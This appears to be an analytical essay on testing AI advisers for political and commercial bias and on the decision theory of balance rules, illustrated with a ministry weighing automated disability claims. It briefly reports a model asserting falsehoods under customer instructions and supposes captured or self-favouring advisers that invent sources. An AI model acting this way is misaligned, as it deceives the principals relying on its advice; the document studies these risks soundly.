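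The choice of grader matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main results, so an Anthropic model was grading Anthropic's models. As a check, the company had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. That agreement is reassuring only if the models don't share a blind spot, and the cases where they disagreed are more informative than the average. Anthropic's constitution forbids evasive vagueness, but according to the company's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives.

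### How a model can pass and still mislead

A paired-prompts grader compares two answers with each other but doesn't check either against the facts. Suppose one user asks an adviser for the case for automating disability claims and another asks for the case against, and both answers give the system's error rate as 3% when it is actually 7%. The pair can still pass if the answers are equally detailed and well argued.

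The scoring can penalise accuracy. Anthropic's grader checks, among other things, whether the two answers have similar "strength of evidence". Where one side has better evidence, honest answers will differ in this respect, so a model could raise its score through false balance. Anthropic separately asks Claude to be accurate on every topic, but this test doesn't measure accuracy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows why accuracy and balance need separate tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a customer's standing instructions required it to assert something false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

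A model can also help both sides equally and still have a leaning. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on paired prompts in 2026, while a Washington Post analysis, as summarised by 商傳媒, found that it gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Both results could be right because they measure different things. The Post also found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, presented both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments.

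OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses realistic, open-ended questions to approximate ordinary use. OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. This is a large omission for advice on racing, because published estimates of America's lead vary so widely that the choice of sources could change the answer.

### Partisan structure beneath balanced answers

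*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examines what happens to partisanship inside a model when a developer trains it to be neutral. It studies two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version was trained only to continue text, while Meta trained the Instruct version further to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

In earlier work Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction inside the Instruct model that separates Republican text from Democratic text. At the 18th of the model's 32 layers, its internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The direction is another list of the same length, ω. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives a partisan score:

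s = h · ω

Text with a positive score resembles Republican tweets, and text with a negative score resembles Democratic ones. Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253. It finished the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice. The Instruct model's scores were all between −0.011 and 0.388, and it answered the political prompts with neutral descriptions or lists of arguments.

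The text showed no Republican lean, even though nearly all the Instruct scores were slightly positive, which seems to suggest one. Tam traced about two-thirds of the average score to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets rather than the model's politics. Much of the rest came from a formal, numbered writing style that Republicans had used more in those tweets. An auditor who relied only on the internal score would have reported a bias that the text didn't show.

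Tam next broke the model's internal state into thousands of smaller features and identified five matching recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden. Some of these were active in the base model, but all five were at zero on every prompt in the Instruct model. When Tam boosted the anti-Biden feature, the base model produced text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still produced a bland description. Tam concludes that the training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's output without removing it, and calls the result functional rather than structural neutrality.

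The evidence that this neutrality is fragile is weaker. Boosting the features didn't change the Instruct model's text, which makes its neutrality look robust. The case for fragility rests mainly on Tam's earlier experiments, in which amplifying the whole partisan direction made the Instruct model reverse its stance and invent political authorities. Ordinary users can't alter a model's internals this way. Tam suspects that a user who reveals a political identity over a long conversation might have a similar effect, but didn't test this. In experiments on other models, answers did shift with the user's stated politics. Tam studied only one small model from 2024, and developers of closed models don't give outsiders the access this kind of work needs.

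The study helps to explain why tests disagree. Many researchers who find a left-wing lean use questionnaires that require the model to agree or disagree with statements. Tam let the model write freely, so it could list arguments without taking a position. A minister who wants a quick yes or no forces the same kind of choice as the questionnaires. If testers have only looked at long, balanced answers, nobody knows how the model will answer that minister.

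### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, study what they call covert political bias. A model can show this bias without stating an opinion, by adding caveats to one side's case or requiring stronger evidence from it. They give an example from GPT-5.5 in which either of two answers might look reasonable alone. The model wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique with more qualifications.

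In the test, models argue for and against each topic in 50 opposed pairs, such as socialism and capitalism. The test produces two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, an AI judge compares the paired answers and looks for 38 slanting techniques, from cherry-picked facts to loaded words. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates how directly and substantially each answer does what the user asked.

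The two scores are used to detect opposite ways of cheating. A model can sound balanced by hedging everything, which makes it unhelpful, or it can be helpful by arguing fully for whatever case the user requests, which makes each answer slanted. The second score's name is misleading because the score is an average of separate ratings. A model that helps one side perfectly and the other only weakly gets the same result as one that is fairly helpful to both.

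| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Phan and colleagues produced the second row by training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, the reward depended only on how helpful the answer was. For the other half they first generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge placed the model's answer on a scale from 1, like the left-leaning text, to 5, like the right-leaning text, and a 3 earned the most. The reward was

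reward = balance × helpfulness

Because the scores for balance and usefulness are multiplied, a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. With invented numbers, a perfectly balanced but useless answer would get 1 × 0 = 0, while a slightly slanted but useful one might get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Adding the scores would have given the useless answer 1 out of a possible 2 for balance alone.

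After this training, the model beat every larger model in the study on both measures. Its score on Anthropic's paired prompts, which it had not trained on, also rose from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone did much less. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions, sentiment consistency improved but helpfulness fell by about as much.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce political slant cheaply if they want to, but weaker evidence that the resulting answers are good. AI judges produced all the scores, although the researchers sensibly used Gemini for training and GPT-5.5 for the final evaluation. More seriously, the training treats the midpoint between two slanted texts as the ideal. Suppose a developer used this method for automation, and one text said the benefits system gets 2% of claims wrong while the other said 20%. The midpoint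 is 11%, but the trial found 7%. Phan and colleagues intend the method only for points on which left and right disagree, and expect it to leave consensus positions unchanged. They also acknowledge that if the two reference texts are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. Before an adviser on automation was trained this way, someone would need to separate the facts from the values.

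### An expert rubric

In October 2026 the evaluation company Forum AI published a method that builds some of that separation into the grading. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists in fields such as intelligence, journalism and law, and turned their reasoning into a flowchart. The best verdict an answer can get is "approximate neutrality", and one co-author, Jillian Fisher, also led the paper arguing that full neutrality is impossible.

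The flowchart starts with the question, because what counts as neutral depends on what the user asked. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of request | What a neutral answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Argues the requested side; refusing is a failure | "Write the case for automating disability claims" |
| Loaded | Corrects the false premise without overcorrecting | "Why are human assessors always wrong?" |
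| "Should" question | Presents the positions fairly without steering | "Should we automate disability claims?" |
| Open-ended | Uses "it's complicated" only if the content really is | "What would automation do to claimants?" |

An answer also fails the rubric if it draws a "false equivalence between evidence-strong and evidence-weak claims". Paired prompts don't check for this, which is the most important difference between the two methods. A model that gave industry-funded doubts the same weight as a hundred solid studies could score well with Anthropic's grader but would fail this rubric.

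Two experts who had not written the neutrality standards agreed fairly well when they applied them to about 160 new answers, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less, at 0.65, about which way the non-neutral answers leaned. An AI judge calibrated on other expert ratings scored 0.86 against the experts' final verdicts on F1, a different measure of accuracy. In a separate experiment on source quality, a Claude-based judge did well at spotting bad sources when given the experts' standards, but barely better than chance when given only a brief description of the task. This is a reason for caution about any grader that works from a short prompt.

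To catch a false equivalence under the rubric, the judge must identify which claim has the stronger evidence, but Goldfarb and colleagues haven't yet validated the part of the system that checks facts. They also keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train for them. This means outsiders can't inspect the questions, whereas anyone can download Anthropic's. Forum AI argues that companies can't credibly evaluate their own models, but it has customers too, so a government buying a model should find out whether the developer is one of them.

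### Testing "should we automate this?"

None of these tests asks about automating disability benefits, but an auditor could adapt each of them to the minister's adviser.

Paired prompts would be the easiest test. One request would come from an official who wants help persuading colleagues to automate, and the other from a colleague who wants to keep the assessors. The test would detect an adviser that gave the official a finished business case and the colleague a few remarks about change being difficult. It would not detect an adviser that left the 15% error rate on mental illness claims out of both answers. It would probably also fail to detect an adviser that never mentioned the option of automating everything except those claims, since neither side asked for it.

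The expert rubric would do better on the error rates, as long as the judge had the trial results. But it would treat "should we automate?" as a "should" question and require balance even on the error rates, so the auditor would have to separate out the factual parts before grading the answer.

To test for commercial bias, the auditor could describe the same ministry to the adviser many times, raising the system's error rate a little each time, and note the rate at which the adviser stops recommending automation. The auditor would then repeat the test with a different company selling the system. If, for example, the adviser stops recommending its own developer's system at 11% errors and a rival's at 9%, the two-point difference measures its favouritism. The auditor doesn't need to decide what the right cut-off is to use this method.

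That wouldn't reveal a lean towards AI in general, which would raise both cut-offs equally. To detect such a lean, the auditor could replace the AI system with a firm of human contractors who work at the same speed and make the same mistakes, much as Trabelsi and colleagues changed only the job title. The recommendations might differ for a good reason, because some claimants object to machines and not to contractors, but the forecasts should stay the same. If the adviser predicts that the contractors' error rate will rise on new claims and the AI's won't, the ministry has found a bias that a test for left-right political bias wouldn't detect.

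These tests all examine one answer at a time. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its work, as do Phan and colleagues, because a slant may emerge only over a long conversation. The city council that gradually came to depend on its model could have run every question through every test here, and each answer might have passed. To catch such a slant, an auditor would have to replay the whole series and check whether the model ever mentioned how many people still knew how to judge a claim.

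## What a balance rule does to a decision

An adviser could pass all of these tests without helping the minister choose better. Whether a balance rule improves a decision depends on what the adviser would have written without it and what the principal does after an inconclusive answer. An invented example with round numbers shows how.

Suppose the minister has to decide whether to hand every disability claim to the AI system at once. If the system is safe, going ahead is worth 10. If it isn't, going ahead costs 30, because the ministry must find and repay wrongly refused claimants after most of its assessors have left. Waiting is worth 0. If p is the chance that the system is safe, going ahead yields on average

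10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

which is positive only when p is above 75%. Before taking advice the minister puts the chance at 50%. Going ahead would then lose 10 on average, so the minister should wait.

An honest adviser studies the evidence and puts the chance at either 90% or 10%, equally often. At 90% the minister goes ahead and gains 6 on average. At 10% the minister waits and gets 0. Honest advice is therefore worth 3 on average.

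If a balance rule requires the adviser to write "both sides have a case" every time, the minister reads the same words whatever the evidence shows. The minister therefore still thinks the chance is 50%, waits, and gets 0, which is 3 less than without the rule.

Few real rules are that strict. A softer rule might let the adviser set out all the evidence but not say which side it favours, leaving the minister to work that out. If the minister misreads the direction of the evidence one time in eight, a report that looks favourable implies an 80% chance of safety, and the advice is worth 1. If the minister misreads it one time in four, a report that looks favourable implies only a 70% chance, which is below the threshold, so the advice is worth nothing.

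### An adviser who always says "go"

The case for the rule is that the adviser may not be honest. Let q be the probability that the adviser is captured, meaning that it serves somebody who profits from automation and says "go" whatever the evidence. A minister who believes every "go" gets 3 from an honest adviser and −10 from a captured one, which averages

3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q

This falls below zero once q passes 3/13, or about 23%. Above that, the balance rule helps, because an adviser who tells the minister nothing is better than one who gives bad advice too often.

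A minister who knows q, the chance that the adviser is captured, can do better by discounting the advice. An honest adviser says "go" half the time and a captured one always does, so after the minister hears "go", the chance that the system is safe is (0.9 + 0.1q) ÷ (1 + q).

| Probability of capture (q) | Chance of safety after "go" | Minister believes every "go" | Minister knows q | Balance rule |
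|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10% | 83% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 20% | 77% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 30% | 72% | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 63% | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Once q rises above 3/13, the chance of safety falls below 75% and following "go" is no longer better than waiting. A minister who knows q then ignores "go" and waits, and so never does worse than under the rule.

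The rule therefore protects only principals who trust the adviser too much. A minister who thinks q is 10% when it is 40% will lose 2.2 on average. Nobody knows q for today's models. Their inflated salary estimates for AI jobs suggest which way they might lean, but not how often they would recommend a bad automation plan. If somebody could measure q, publishing it would work better than the balance rule when q is below 23% and equally well when it is above, provided ministers used the number.

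The direction of capture matters too. An adviser captured by opponents of automation would always recommend waiting, and would be worth 3 − 3q to this minister. This value is never negative, because the minister would have waited without advice.

### Why a rational reader prefers the undegraded report

The last two columns of the table illustrate a general result by the statistician David Blackwell. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951) started from an earlier definition, under which one source of information is more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every possible decision. Under Blackwell's own definition, the less informative source is a copy of the more informative one with randomness added. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell 1953) proved that the two definitions agree, without limiting the number of possible outcomes. In the modern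 terms of QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with the original signal as with a copy that has extra randomness.

One half of the proof is easy. A minister who holds the candid report can always scramble it or throw it away, then act as if the degraded report had arrived. With the candid report, the minister can therefore use every strategy available with the degraded one, and some others.

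The example is a chain of such copies. A captured adviser gives the honest report but changes "wait" to "go" with probability q. The balanced report then replaces either word with the same sentence. Neither step can make the advice more valuable to a rational reader.

This looks like a complete argument against balance rules, but it needs several assumptions:

- The reader updates beliefs correctly and knows how the adviser produces its reports, including q. Experiments have to show how closely real readers come to this.
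- Nobody else reacts to what the principal knows. In a race that can fail. If a rival learns that a company will soon find out whether its system is safe, the rival may rush to launch first, and the company could end up worse off for being informed.
- The principal bears the consequences. Suppose an unsafe system costs the public 200, of which the company that launches it pays only 30. A candid 90% would send the company ahead, although the public would then lose 11 on average. Under the balance rule the company would have waited.
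- The rule doesn't change the evidence. In practice an adviser who may not use its findings has little reason to look for them.

The assumption about who bears the consequences is the most serious problem for advice on racing, because many of the people at risk have no part in the decision. But this is a weak argument for balance, since keeping a company ignorant protects the public only if an ignorant company holds back. Making the company pay for the full harm would address the problem more directly.

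### When the default is to carry on

So far, the minister has waited when the report was inconclusive. Suppose instead that the ministry has already signed the contract and told its assessors to look for other jobs, and that the minister will go ahead unless somebody clearly warns against it. "Both sides have a case" is not a clear warning, so the minister goes ahead every time and loses 10 on average.

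| Adviser | Minister waits unless told to go | Minister goes ahead unless told to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 3 |
| Under the balance rule | 0 | −10 |
| Captured with probability q | 3 − 13q | 3 − 13q |

For the minister in the right-hand column, the balance rule is as bad as an adviser who is certain to be captured. An adviser with any smaller chance of capture is better, because an honest adviser will sometimes say "stop". The same sentence thus leads one minister to hold back and the other to go ahead, so the rule cannot have neutral effects even if its drafters intend it to.

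In a race, going ahead at 50% can be the right choice. On the original figures it is a mistake, and one could object that the rule isn't to blame for it. But suppose waiting loses 12 because a rival pulls ahead. Going ahead at 50% loses only 10. With candid advice, the principal would go ahead at 90% and gain 6, and would wait at 10% and lose 12, for an average of −3. Under the balance rule the average is −10. The rule now lowers the average by 7, more than twice as much as it did for the minister who could wait without loss.

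### Does balance favour racing?

One could argue from these figures that a balance rule, however fair it sounds, helps whoever wants to keep racing, but each premise of that argument is open to challenge.

1. In a race, companies and governments keep going unless they get a clear reason to stop. This describes most AI developers well enough. It is less true of a regulator that must approve a system before anyone uses it, or of a ministry that hasn't started. A serious accident could also reverse the default for a while.
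2. A report that always finds a case on both sides never gives a clear reason to stop. That is true of the fixed sentence in the example. It is false of a rule that demands both cases and still allows a forecast, since "there is a 10% chance that this is safe" is a clear reason in any format. And a principal surrounded by enthusiasts might be alarmed to learn that a serious opposing case exists at all.
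3. Without the rule, advisers would sometimes give such a reason. An honest adviser would, but a captured one wouldn't, and the developers who build the advisers are in the race themselves. Candid advice would also tell some hesitant principals to speed up.
4. Carrying on by mistake does more harm than stopping by mistake. The example assumes this by setting 30 against 10. People who fear a rival's victory would say that a lost lead may be permanent, and would put the larger number on the other side.

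If all four claims hold, a balance rule removes some of the warnings that would have stopped a dangerous project and encourages competitors to move faster. The claim about clear reasons depends most on how officials draft the rule. The argument succeeds against a rule that hides the strength of the evidence, but it has little force against one that only requires the adviser to explain the opposing case before giving its own assessment.

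The disagreement over which mistake is worse is harder to resolve, but it doesn't justify the strict rule. Someone who thinks losing the race would be the disaster should also want an adviser who can say so when the evidence supports that view.

### The value of waiting to learn

So far, "wait" has meant giving up on the plan, but a principal can also postpone it to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied that option for irreversible choices such as developing a wilderness. If people may later learn more about the benefits of preserving the land, keeping it intact for now has an extra value, which a planner who ignores the prospect of learning will miss. Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and also credits Claude Henry's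 work from the same year.

In the example, suppose that a delay would reveal for certain whether the benefits system is safe. Half the time it is, and the minister goes ahead and gains 10. Otherwise, the minister drops it and gets 0. Learning first is therefore worth 5 − d on average, where d is the cost of delay. The minister can also combine candid advice with delay. After hearing "90%", the minister gains 6 on average by going ahead at once, or 9 − d by checking first. After hearing "10%", the minister gets 0 by dropping the plan, or 1 − d on average by checking.

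| Cost of delay (d) | Best result with the balanced report | Best result with candid advice | What the balance rule costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A balance rule does no harm when the principal can easily find out the truth, because the adviser's opinion is then redundant. It does the most harm when delay is very harmful, which is how people who want to race describe their own situation. If they are right, they have the most to lose from an adviser that won't take a position.

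Estimates of d, the loss from delay, may be wrong or differ in what they include. One adviser might count patients who wait longer for a medicine, while another might count only the developer's lost revenue. Reporting that "some say 1 and others say 6" doesn't help the principal choose, because the best choice differs between those values. Reporting the thresholds would be more useful. Learning first is worthwhile if d is below 5 after a balanced report, but only if d is below 3 after a candid report of 90%. The principal can then check whether believable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

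The calculation also assumes that a decision-maker learns something by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that in Arrow and Fisher's model information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Some facts about AI do arrive that way, for instance from other countries' experience or from safety research. Others may come only from using the system, so a minister who waits would bear the losses from delay without learning them.

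A small trial is one compromise. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some standard conclusions need changing when developers can choose how much to build instead of all or nothing. Suppose the ministry automates a tenth of its claims, learns whether the system is safe and then decides about the rest. A safe system still brings 10 in total, and an unsafe one loses only 3. The average is 3.5 before subtracting the loss from delay, so the trial is better than acting on candid advice alone if that loss is less than 0.5. This works for benefit claims because automating a tenth of them does about a tenth of the harm. It may not work for a frontier AI system, where a single copy outside anyone's control could do the full damage.

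### Two advocates or one neutral adviser

A principal who doubts that any adviser is neutral could hire two who openly argue opposite sides, much as courts hear from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for this arrangement that concerns the advisers' effort more than their honesty.

In the model in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for A, for B, for both or for neither. Searching for either kind takes effort that the decision maker can't observe. Outsiders can't verify the evidence, so a contract can't pay an agent for finding it, and the agent's pay has to depend on the final decision. The decision maker chooses A if the agent finds evidence only for A, and B if the agent finds evidence only for B. If the agent finds both,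 they cancel out and the decision maker keeps the status quo, as when the agent finds nothing.

Because evidence for A and evidence for B cancel out, it is hard to motivate one neutral agent to search for both. Suppose the agent earns the same whether the decision is A or B. If it has already found evidence for A, searching for B can only push the decision back to the status quo, so it will search only if it earns more under the status quo. If it has found nothing for A, searching for B can only move the decision away from the status quo, so it will search only if it earns less under the status quo. No pay scale can meet both conditions, and paying more for B than for A would not help, because it would make the agent an advocate for B.

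Using two advocates avoids this problem. Each searches for evidence for one side and gets paid only if that side wins. Suppose each search costs K and has probability x of finding something. An advocate wins by finding evidence when the other doesn't, which happens with probability x(1 − x). A prize of K ÷ [x(1 − x)] therefore just covers the cost of a search on average, so the decision maker gets both searches without overpaying for either.

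The advantage shrinks when evidence turns up at different times. Beniers and colleagues point out that once one advocate has found something, the other can at best restore the status quo, and will give up unless that is rewarded too. But with that reward in place, an advocate can sometimes collect it for doing nothing. Suppose each kind of evidence exists half the time, a period's search finds existing evidence half the time, and each search costs 1. By their formulas, with two periods available, each advocate collects 4.25 more than the searching costs. If one advocate finishes before the other starts, that surplus falls to 0.5, but the process takes twice as long, and a government in a race might not want to wait. European budgets work in this order, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

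The model also assumes that advocates can't forge or hide what they find. AI systems can invent sources, and one trained to win arguments might do so more often. But a minister's staff can look up a citation or rerun a calculation. If they can check the evidence, they could reward an AI adviser for accuracy instead of for the decision reached, and much of the reason for preferring advocates disappears.

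### When both advisers lean the same way

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, examine advice that nobody can check. Two experts know the truth exactly, but each wants a somewhat different decision from the one that is best for the principal. They advise the principal in turn, and the second hears what the first says.

Suppose a ministry could safely automate some share of claims, between 0 and 1, and its only expert always wants the minister to automate 0.025 more than that. The expert can't credibly give an exact figure, because the minister would expect exaggeration. In the standard one-expert model, the expert can at most tell the minister which of four bands contains the safe share, and the top band runs from 0.6 to 1. Krishna and Morgan work out an example that adds a second expert, who wants 0.11 more than the safe share. The top band then runs from 0.34 to 1, so the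 minister knows less than before for most safe shares above a third. They show that, in general, consulting a second expert who leans the same way as the first brings no benefit.

When the experts lean in opposite directions and at least one is not an extremist, consulting both always helps. Over part of the range, they reveal the truth exactly, even if neither would have revealed anything alone. Two extremists reveal nothing, and adding an extremist who speaks last doesn't help either. In the benefits case, the minister would learn no more from one adviser who always says "go" and another who always says "wait" than from being told "both sides have a case". The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

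A minister who asks two AI developers' models about automation is probably getting advice biased in the same direction, since both companies sell AI. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) gives a very similar example, in which a policy is beneficial with probability 0.5 and biased experts always recommend it. If almost all experts are biased, consulting two is hardly better than consulting one, because both will usually be biased and recommend the policy.

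On the minister's figures, a second opinion helps if the two advisers are captured independently. Suppose both see the same evidence, each is captured with probability q, and the minister goes ahead only if both say "go". One honest adviser is enough to stop a bad plan, so the average result is 3 − 13q². At q = 30% this is 1.8, compared with −0.9 for one adviser. At q = 90% it is −7.5. If the same cause captures both advisers, such as the same enthusiasm in their training text, the second adds nothing at any value of q.

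Krishna and Morgan also observe that the principal would surely gain if neither expert knew about the other. This is hard to arrange with lobbyists in a capital city, but the principal can do it with AI models by consulting them in two separate conversations.

### One model, many principals

A single model can advise many principals at once, so one mistake can affect all of them. Suppose a hundred ministries are considering the same unsafe benefits system. An honest adviser with the evidence described above wrongly says "go" in one out of ten such cases. If each ministry has its own adviser and the advisers err independently, about ten ministries go ahead and lose a total of 300. If all hundred use one model, there is a 90% chance that none goes ahead and a 10% chance that all do, losing a total of 3,000.

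The average loss is 300 either way, so sharing an adviser is worse only if failures do more harm together than they would separately. They might, because ten early failures would warn the other ninety ministries, while a hundred simultaneous ones would come too late to warn anyone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against relying on the analogy with farming, where a single crop can fail everywhere at once, and finds that some considerations favour a shared algorithm. Sharing can also make the average outcome worse. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that welfare can fall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative available to each of them.

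Sharing also destroys the benefit of a second opinion. Three independent honest advisers, each right 90% of the time, would be right by majority vote about 97% of the time, and their advice would be worth 4.4 to the minister instead of 3. Three copies of one model come nowhere near that. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents running the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.68 between their errors. The effective number of independent forecasters among N is

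N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)r]

where r is the correlation. For ten agents this gives about 1.4. Together they answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% that one agent managed alone.

Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This gives little reason to expect today's stronger models to make more varied mistakes.

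Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and calls the models in effect "a single oracle with noise". But this measure exaggerates how alike they are, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If three people made unrelated guesses that scattered by about 20 points around 50%, their errors would have a correlation of roughly 0.86 because none of them knew the answers. The figure shows that averaging the three models would remove little of their error, but not that they share a particular fault. The better evidence for a shared fault is that all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to experienced human forecasters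 on the same platform and found none, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline, because two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts even if neither depends on the other. For a ministry, the cause of the agreement may matter less than the consequence, since two advisers who fail on the same hard questions give no protection on those questions, even if they fail for unrelated reasons.

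A ministry can choose advisers by their record of mistakes instead of by company name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers overstates the diversity of a group of models, and that an audit has to compare how the models behave. Choosing this way need not mean accepting a worse adviser. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that for many tasks there are several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

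A further problem is that a model consulted by rivals in a race may tell each that the other is about to speed up. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices in coordination games even when the payoffs rewarded different ones, while human players diverged.

A balance rule would stop a shared model from mistakenly telling a hundred ministries to go ahead, but it would also stop the model from warning them. If the ministries were going ahead by default and the system was unsafe, they would be certain to lose a combined 3,000 under the rule, compared with a 10% chance of that loss with an honest shared adviser.

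## What experiments show about balanced advice

The argument that candid advice beats balanced advice depends on readers drawing the right conclusions from what they read. If such readers knew that 93% of experts agreed on something, reading one comment from each side wouldn't change their estimate of how much the experts agree, but real readers are less consistent.

### When readers can see the true split

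*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) started with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Critics had mostly praised five films and were divided on the other five. One group also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, and knew that Koehler had chosen them this way. That group distinguished less sharply between the praised films and the others. The effect was small in two versions of the experiment, at about 0.3 standard deviations. It was about 0.6 in a third version, which had participants rate each excerpt so that they would pay attention to it.

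Koehler then ran an experiment on economic questions with 393 participants. Each saw one of four statements and the percentages of a panel of leading American economists who agreed with it, were uncertain or disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxi fares rise at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
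| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On carbon taxes and taxi fares, these comments made the panel seem clearly more divided than it was and made people less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On automation and the minimum wage, the comments made little difference.

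Participants could have calculated the correct answer to one of Koehler's questions, which asked for the probability that two economists picked at random from the panel would share an opinion. The correct answer is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, for the carbon tax and about 34% for automation. People who had read the paired comments distinguished less clearly between the two kinds of issue in their answers. But the comments had no clear effect on predictions of how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement.

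Participants also rated the economists' agreement as a better basis for policy when the supportive comment came first (3.25 on a five-point scale, against 2.87). An AI adviser that gives each side a paragraph of equal length could therefore still sway the reader by which paragraph it puts first.

### Repairing the damage

Stating the weight of the evidence in words seems to work better than a table. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) describes three experiments in which Megan Imundo and David Rapp showed people statements by climate change deniers, either alone or with arguments from climate scientists. The deniers' statements lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a scientist's argument accompanied them. Imundo (2021) reports that participants who then read a statement stressing the broad expert consensus showed no such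 drop, and that some of their beliefs moved closer to the evidence. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes a separate experiment in which a message about the consensus also cancelled the effect of falsely balanced coverage on how much agreement people perceived.

These results seem to conflict with Koehler's, since the paired comments misled his participants even though they all saw the exact percentages. But his experiments had no group that didn't see the percentages, so they can't show how much worse the error would have been without them. Wording may also explain part of the difference, because readers of a table have to work out for themselves that 93% against 2% means the question is nearly settled. Timing is a less likely explanation, because Koehler's participants perceived as much agreement when the table came before the comments as when it came after.

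Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested a different remedy, adding more people to the side with better evidence. In three laboratory experiments, 887 people watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three advocates of vaccination face three deniers, while others saw five advocates face one denier. The extra advocates did not measurably reduce the influence of denial on viewers, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. Warning viewers about false balance before the debate did reduce it, whether or not an advocate answered the denier's claims. The participants were mostly university students, so the finding may not apply to everyone.

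Schmid and colleagues' result suggests that readers may not notice the proportions when an adviser gives five paragraphs to the strong side and one to the weak side. This matters because people often understand due weight as a rule about space. It is safer to say that nearly all the evidence points one way, and then explain the minority view as briefly or as fully as the reader needs.

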